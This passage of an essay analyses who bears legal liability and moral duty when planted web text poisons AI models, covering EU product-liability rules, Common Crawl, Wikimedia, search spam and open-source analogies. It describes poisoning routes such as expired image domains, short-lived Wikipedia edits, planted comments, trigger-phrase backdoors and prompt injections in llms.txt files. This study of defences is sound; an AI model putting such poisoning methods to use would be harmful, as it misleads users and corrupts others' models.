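In many states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The medical fact-checking screen built by Alber, Yang and colleagues would be useful evidence. The lab would reply that the screen raises false alarms and that its test results might not reflect ordinary use. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the lab couldn't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It could still blame the supplement company or argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury.

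Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a person harmed by a poisoned model would not have to prove that the lab was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. If the claim was plausible, a court could order the lab to disclose relevant evidence, and could presume a defect if the lab refused. The court could also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant showed that it was likely but technical complexity made proving it excessively difficult.

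Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The directive's explanatory notes give the example of an outsider who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. If the chatbot was defective, the lab would owe the user full compensation and could then try to recover money from the supplement company. The old directive from 1985 has a similar rule, but it was never clear that it covered software. The user must still prove a defect, and a planted page doesn't prove one by itself.

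The user's biggest difficulty may be that the new directive's explanatory notes exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court ruled that a column's harmful health advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The columnist had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A lab could argue that its chatbot is like the newspaper. The user could answer that the chatbot selected the study, treated it as reliable and wrote advice for her situation, all of which are functions of software. Her argument seems better, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

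GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 reached the market before 9 December 2026, so the old directive would normally govern claims about them. If either model were substantially modified later, it could count as a new product and fall under the new rules. If another company had built the medical chatbot on the lab's model, she could sue that company as the manufacturer and perhaps the lab as the maker of a defective component.

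Wherever she sued, she would need evidence that the planted study had led to the answer. If the chatbot found the study through search, a saved copy of the answer with a link to the study might be enough. If the model had learned the claim in training, even finding the study in the training data wouldn't prove that it had led to the answer.

The lab's own records might help the victim. A company that follows the EU's safety and security chapter must report serious harm to someone's health to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, or within 10 days if somebody died. It must also analyse the root cause and keep the records for at least five years. These reports go to regulators, so she would probably need a court order to see them. In its analysis, the lab could trace the claim to the planted study only if it had recorded where its training text came from, page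 by page, as the UK code recommends.

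## How responsibility should be divided among planters, hosts, crawlers and labs

Existing law gives hardly anyone a clear duty to keep planted text out of AI models, so who ought to do it is largely a moral and practical question. Suppose a visitor to the small gardening site knowingly posts a false comment that a weedkiller is harmless to dogs. A crawler copies the page, a lab trains on it, and a chatbot repeats the claim to a dog owner, whose dog falls ill. Those to blame for the illness may not be the same people or companies that should have kept the claim from reaching the dog's owner.

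### Blame for harm and the duty to prevent it

Blame for a past act depends heavily on what the person knew and intended, while a duty to prevent harm depends more on what someone is able to do and how much money or effort it would take. A burglar is fully to blame for a burglary, but the bank still has a duty to lock its vault. If the bank leaves the vault open, its customers can blame it for carelessness without blaming the burglar any less.

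Holding one party responsible doesn't make the others less responsible. If a commenter plants poisoned text and a lab trains on it without checking its data, the commenter is guilty of planting it and the lab is still at fault for not checking.

### Four grounds for assigning responsibility

| Ground | Question | Answer in the weedkiller example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Who meant to deceive? | The commenter |
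| Control | Who could have stopped the comment? | The host, the crawler or the lab |
| Cost of prevention | Who could have stopped it most cheaply? | Perhaps the developer of the comment software |
| Benefit | Who gains from using the text? | The lab |

Intent is mainly a reason for blame. Control matters for both blame and duty, since it makes no sense to hold people responsible for something they couldn't affect. But several parties had control at different stages between the page and the model, so we can't use control alone to decide which of them should have acted.

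The cost of prevention can help decide who should be responsible. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if they did nothing wrong. For poisoning, that may be someone other than planters, hosts, crawlers and labs, such as the developers of the most common publishing system, who could make its default comment settings safer. But these developers meant no harm and gain little from AI training.

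Benefiting from a text is a poor reason to blame someone for its lies, because using the text doesn't make them its author, but it is a better reason to ask them to pay for precautions.

### Blaming whoever plants the content

The case for blaming planters is that they know the content is false or harmful, they publish it to change what a model does, and there would be no attack without them. In the weedkiller example, only the planter wanted the dog owner to believe the claim.

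Planters aren't all equally to blame. Germain chose a harmless subject and then told the public what he had done. If the FBI is right, the Oregon man used the same method to steal from people. Even if sabotage can sometimes be justified as protest, the saboteur is still responsible for harm to users who had no part in the dispute.

The main objection is that many planters are anonymous, foreign or otherwise out of reach. The Social Design Agency is in Moscow, and its leaked plans run to April 2026, well after the first sanctions against it. Being out of reach doesn't make planters less guilty or shift their guilt to whoever is easiest to sue, but it means blame alone will deter few of the most determined ones.

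Some of the companies that planters depend on can be pressed to act against them. A hosting company suspended the three imitation encyclopedias about Armenia, but not until two days after the election. Prevention therefore has to come mostly from people who did nothing wrong.

### Giving labs most of the duty

The argument for giving labs most of the responsibility for preventing poisoning is that a lab chooses its training data, is the last party that can check the data before training, and gains the most from using it. All three points are true of a large company that runs its own crawler and sells access to its models.

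Labs can object that they have no reliable way to detect planted text, and that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The evidence supports their claim about detection, both for web pages and for finished models.

A lab can take useful precautions against planted pages without recognising any of them. It can check hashes, replace Wikipedia text that editors have since reverted, treat comments more cautiously than articles, and record where and when it collected each page. The difficulty of detection is a good objection to a duty to catch every planted page, but it doesn't excuse a lab that takes none of these precautions.

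The argument from benefit is much weaker for a university that trains a model for research and gives it away. Such developers also face an extra risk because, as Graf and colleagues point out, open projects publish their data sources and filtering tools, which an attacker could study. Holding them to the same standard as OpenAI would penalise them for the openness that lets other researchers look for poison. It would make more sense for the duty to grow with the number of people who rely on a model and the harm that a wrong answer could do.

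### Why nobody checked: the Mozilla study

The premise that labs check the data last holds only if they do check it. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, found that Common Crawl and the developers who used its data each left much of the filtering to somebody else.

Common Crawl had only three employees when Baack interviewed its director and main crawl engineer. The organisation deliberately keeps hate speech in its archive so that researchers can measure it. The director said it was "sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification".

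Of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023, at least 30 used a filtered version of Common Crawl, and most developers left the filtering to someone else by taking an existing version. The makers of those versions had often designed them for a particular model of their own and didn't update the filters afterwards in response to new uses or criticism. The filters mostly removed pornography and boilerplate. One popular version, Pile-CC, kept pages similar to those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.

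A planted page could thus pass through three organisations, each with some reason to think checking was another's job. Baack didn't interview the developers, so their expectations are inferred from their papers and choice of data. The study also examined toxic and biased text rather than poisoning, and large labs may filter much more carefully now. Still, even reputable datasets need checking. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, reports finding propaganda even in high-quality curated datasets.

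Common Crawl's position has changed little. In October 2025 it added quality and subject labels developed by IBM, according to its *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025). The labels make pages easier to filter, but users still choose what to filter out. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2026), lists the organisation's values as preserving knowledge, openness and scientific advancement. Skrenta wants AI systems built on public web data to be accountable, but doesn't offer to vet the data for them. Common Crawl's terms of use also contain an indemnity, which makes users cover costs and damages that would otherwise fall on the organisation.

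### What dataset maintainers and crawlers can guarantee

A maintainer's mistake affects everyone who uses the dataset, and the maintainer is often the only one who saw the original content. This is a strong argument for making maintainers guarantee integrity, meaning that users get exactly what the maintainer collected.

Many maintainers are small non-profits that never promised anyone vetted data. Common Crawl's November 2026 archive has 2.2 billion pages. Someone who looked at each for one second, without sleeping, would need

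$$\frac{2.2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 70 \text{ years}.$$

The objection is convincing if the guarantee has to cover truth, but much less so if it has to cover integrity, because a program can compute a hash for each file as it collects them. LAION never promised that its pictures were accurately captioned, but its lists of addresses allowed split-view poisoning, which only someone with the original files could prevent.

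Wikimedia staff argued over the same distinction in 2020. In *Okapi*, an employee, RBrounley_WMF (2020), proposed offering large users five versions of each Wikipedia, from a raw feed to a "safest" one that would hold back some edits for up to a day. Carlini and colleagues later recommended a similar hold.

Colleagues objected to the labels. One warned that calling information "safe" could have legal implications, and thought it better to supply objective measurements and let each company decide what to call safe. Another pointed out that software can detect slurs and spam but not whether a vaccine's release date is correct.

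Wikimedia's current credibility signals largely follow this advice. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* describes them as "not filters, rankings, or value judgements". According to *Credibility Signals v1.1*, they are meant to help a customer decide whether to take a particular version of an article. A maintainer's duty can reasonably end at supplying evidence without a verdict, as long as the evidence is good enough to act on. A lab that ignores such evidence can't blame Wikimedia for a vandalised article.

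Skrenta (2025) explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that Common Crawl can't edit its published archives without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks it to remove pages, it leaves them out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools, but it doesn't change the old files. A planted page would therefore remain in those files.

Common Crawl could help by publicly warning about planted pages, without changing its archive. It already publishes a list of legal opt-out requests because many of its users didn't know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). It could publish a similar list of pages that investigators have shown to be planted, and labs could remove those pages from their own copies.

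This would also preserve evidence for researchers. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network's articles, and Google searched it for prompt injections to learn what the people who plant them are trying to achieve. Both investigations would have been harder if Common Crawl had quietly deleted this material.

Maintainers can also search for some kinds of planted text. According to Search Engine Journal, the strictest test in Common Crawl's study of llms.txt files flagged ten files, four of which contained real prompt injections. Staff can easily review that many by hand. But the test worked because instructions to a model have recognisable wording, so it wouldn't detect a false claim about weedkiller.

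### Asking hosts to moderate

Hosts can act earliest, since a comment they delete before any crawler arrives never reaches a lab. They also tend to know their subject, so the owner of a gardening site might spot a false claim about weedkiller that automatic filters would miss.

Moderation takes time, and most hosts get nothing in return from AI training, which many of them oppose. Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, has demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting publishers' content and remove what it already has.

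Crawling also costs hosts money. Bots cause 65% of the most expensive traffic at Wikimedia. According to Press Gazette, Skrenta told The Atlantic that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. Even if that justified copying a page, it wouldn't oblige the page's owner to make it fit for training.

One reply is that hosts owe their readers some care anyway. The dog owner could have read the comment on the gardening site, so deleting it would protect people as well as models. This argument applies to false claims but not to backdoors, since a trigger phrase may be meaningless and harmless to readers. Hosts can reasonably moderate for their readers and leave protection against backdoors to the labs.

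Hosts that want to be in the training data or get paid for it are a different case. Common Crawl publishes a guide for marketers on staying visible in the crawl used to train AI systems. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. Wikimedia has paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others, which *Mining the commons* compares to fencing off common land for private gain.

A host that sells text to AI companies can't claim that it never agreed to let them use it. Reddit's defence that r/poisonai is obvious satire is fair to its readers, but a paying customer could reasonably ask Reddit to label the group's posts. Wikipedia's volunteers are in a weaker position than Reddit or the AI companies that pay it, because they moderate the content but don't share in the payments.

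### The comparison with search spam

People were planting text to manipulate search engines long before language models existed. They filled pages with keywords or posted links in comment sections to make a site rank higher. Search companies did most to fight this spam, because poor results could have driven users away.

Hosts helped fight comment spam when it took them no effort. In 2005, Google, Yahoo and MSN agreed to give no credit in search rankings to links marked "nofollow", and blogging software began marking links in comments automatically. Publishing systems could also mark whole comments in a standard way, so that labs could treat them separately from the article.

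Common Crawl's history with spam also shows how much depends on who is harmed. In 2011 it doubted whether it should remove spam, since people who build spam filters need examples. It later made avoiding spam a priority, partly because its crawler could get stuck in networks of junk pages. By the time of Baack's study, spam was the only problem for which staff monitored the crawl and intervened manually. Common Crawl also chose a way of ranking sites that its staff thought would resist spam. Planted comments and propaganda don't slow the crawler down, so Common Crawl has no such reason to act on them.

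The comparison with search spam fits retrieval well because a chatbot's search tool is a kind of search engine. It fits training less well, because a lab can't lower the ranking of a page that a finished model has already learned from. A backdoor is also harder to notice than search spam, since it stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, while anyone who gets a page of junk can complain.

Hosts have a reason to follow search engines' rules because search engines send visitors to the sites they index. Training crawlers don't send visitors, so hosts don't have the same incentive to follow their rules.

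### The comparison with open-source software

Software companies also build products with free code written by strangers. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Someone calling himself Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained it. It is hard to argue that this volunteer, who gave the tool away without a warranty, owed the public more protection than the companies that built products on it did.

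The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, divides responsibility in a similar way. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over the free components they put in their products, while the non-profits that support open-source projects have much lighter duties. By analogy, a commercial lab would have a manufacturer's duties, and Common Crawl and LAION would have the lighter ones.

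A web page differs from a software component, though, because people who publish a package usually mean others to build on it, and they give it a name and version number. The owner of the gardening site was writing for gardeners. A software company can, at least in principle, get to know its suppliers, but no lab could get to know the owners of two billion pages.

Developers can withdraw a compromised software package and release a clean version within hours, but a lab may have to retrain a poisoned model. Freund found the XZ backdoor because logins had become slightly slower, but a poisoned model may show no such symptom. The comparison with software works better for datasets than for single pages because datasets have publishers and versions, so hashes and recall notices make sense for them.

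### Who could have prevented each case, and who did act

The table leaves out planters because they could have prevented every case by not planting anything. The costs are rough judgements, and the first three cases are simulations or measurements rather than known attacks.

| Case | Host | Crawler or dataset maintainer | Lab or search provider | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains in image lists | Renew the domain: cheap, but no reason to | Publish hashes: cheap during collection | Check hashes: cheap, but loses many good images | Hashes now exist for six datasets; Carlini and colleagues added a check to img2dataset |
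| Short-lived Wikipedia edits | Revert them: volunteers' time | Hold the snapshot or copy in random order: some engineering | Replace reverted text: some engineering | Wikimedia made snapshots less frequent, apparently for other reasons |
| Planted comments | Moderate or require accounts: time and fewer comments | Mark comments in extracted text: some engineering | Filter or drop comments: little work, but loses useful text | No known response |
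| Pravda network | Same party as the planter | Publish a list of known domains: cheap | Block those domains: cheap, but other sites carry the claims | Viginum and others exposed the network |
| Germain's hot-dog page | Same party as the planter | Lower the page's ranking: cheap once known | Don't state a single page's claim as fact: fewer firm answers | Google's and ChatGPT's answers later changed |
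| DuckDuckGo's rabies answer | Label the Reddit group: cheap | Lower the false article's ranking: cheap once known | Look for a second reliable source: slower answers | DuckDuckGo corrected the answer |
| Poison Fountain | Takes part by choice | Flag known samples: fairly cheap | Filter samples and test code: moderate | Not publicly known |

Labs and search providers can do something useful in every row, which supports giving them the largest share of the duty. Maintainers have the best options when somebody alters content after collection or just before a snapshot. If a page was false from the start, the claim has to be checked against other sources, and labs and search providers are better placed to do that than a maintainer who only passes on copies.

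Companies mostly acted when the public could see the mistake, as in the DuckDuckGo case. Outside researchers found most of the weaknesses in training data, and maintainers acted after hearing from them. Google did search Common Crawl, but for attacks on AI systems that browse the web rather than on models trained on it. Labs could make outside help more useful by giving people somewhere to report planted pages and by saying whether they had removed them.

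### Who should pay

Whoever can prevent a problem most cheaply doesn't have to bear the cost. Wikimedia could delay the release of its snapshots by a day and charge the expense to the labs that want them. Common Crawl could maintain a list of planted pages, funded by the companies that train on its archive.

OpenAI is already among Common Crawl's donors, according to Press Gazette, though Skrenta says that donations from AI companies and others cover a small fraction of its needs. Wikimedia has called on AI companies to take responsibility for how they use Wikipedia, but Techzine's *Wikimedia calls on AI companies to use paid API* describes this as a request to pay for access and credit sources. Labs could include money for specific safeguards in such donations and payments.

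Baack recommends that separate organisations filter Common Crawl openly and keep improving their filters. They would take on the job that Common Crawl, filter makers and model developers had left to one another, and small labs would benefit most. But planters could also study a public filter, and a mistake in it would affect every lab that relied on it. Baack wants several filtered versions for different cultures and purposes, so each mistake would affect fewer labs.

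None of this would compensate the owner of the sick dog. If nobody can identify the commenter, either the owner or the lab has to pay the vet's bill. The lab chose to train on comments it couldn't check, and it can spread the cost over millions of customers. A commercial lab should therefore pay if the owner can show that its chatbot gave the advice and that following it made the dog ill. A university that released a research model with a clear warning against relying on it has a much better case for not paying.
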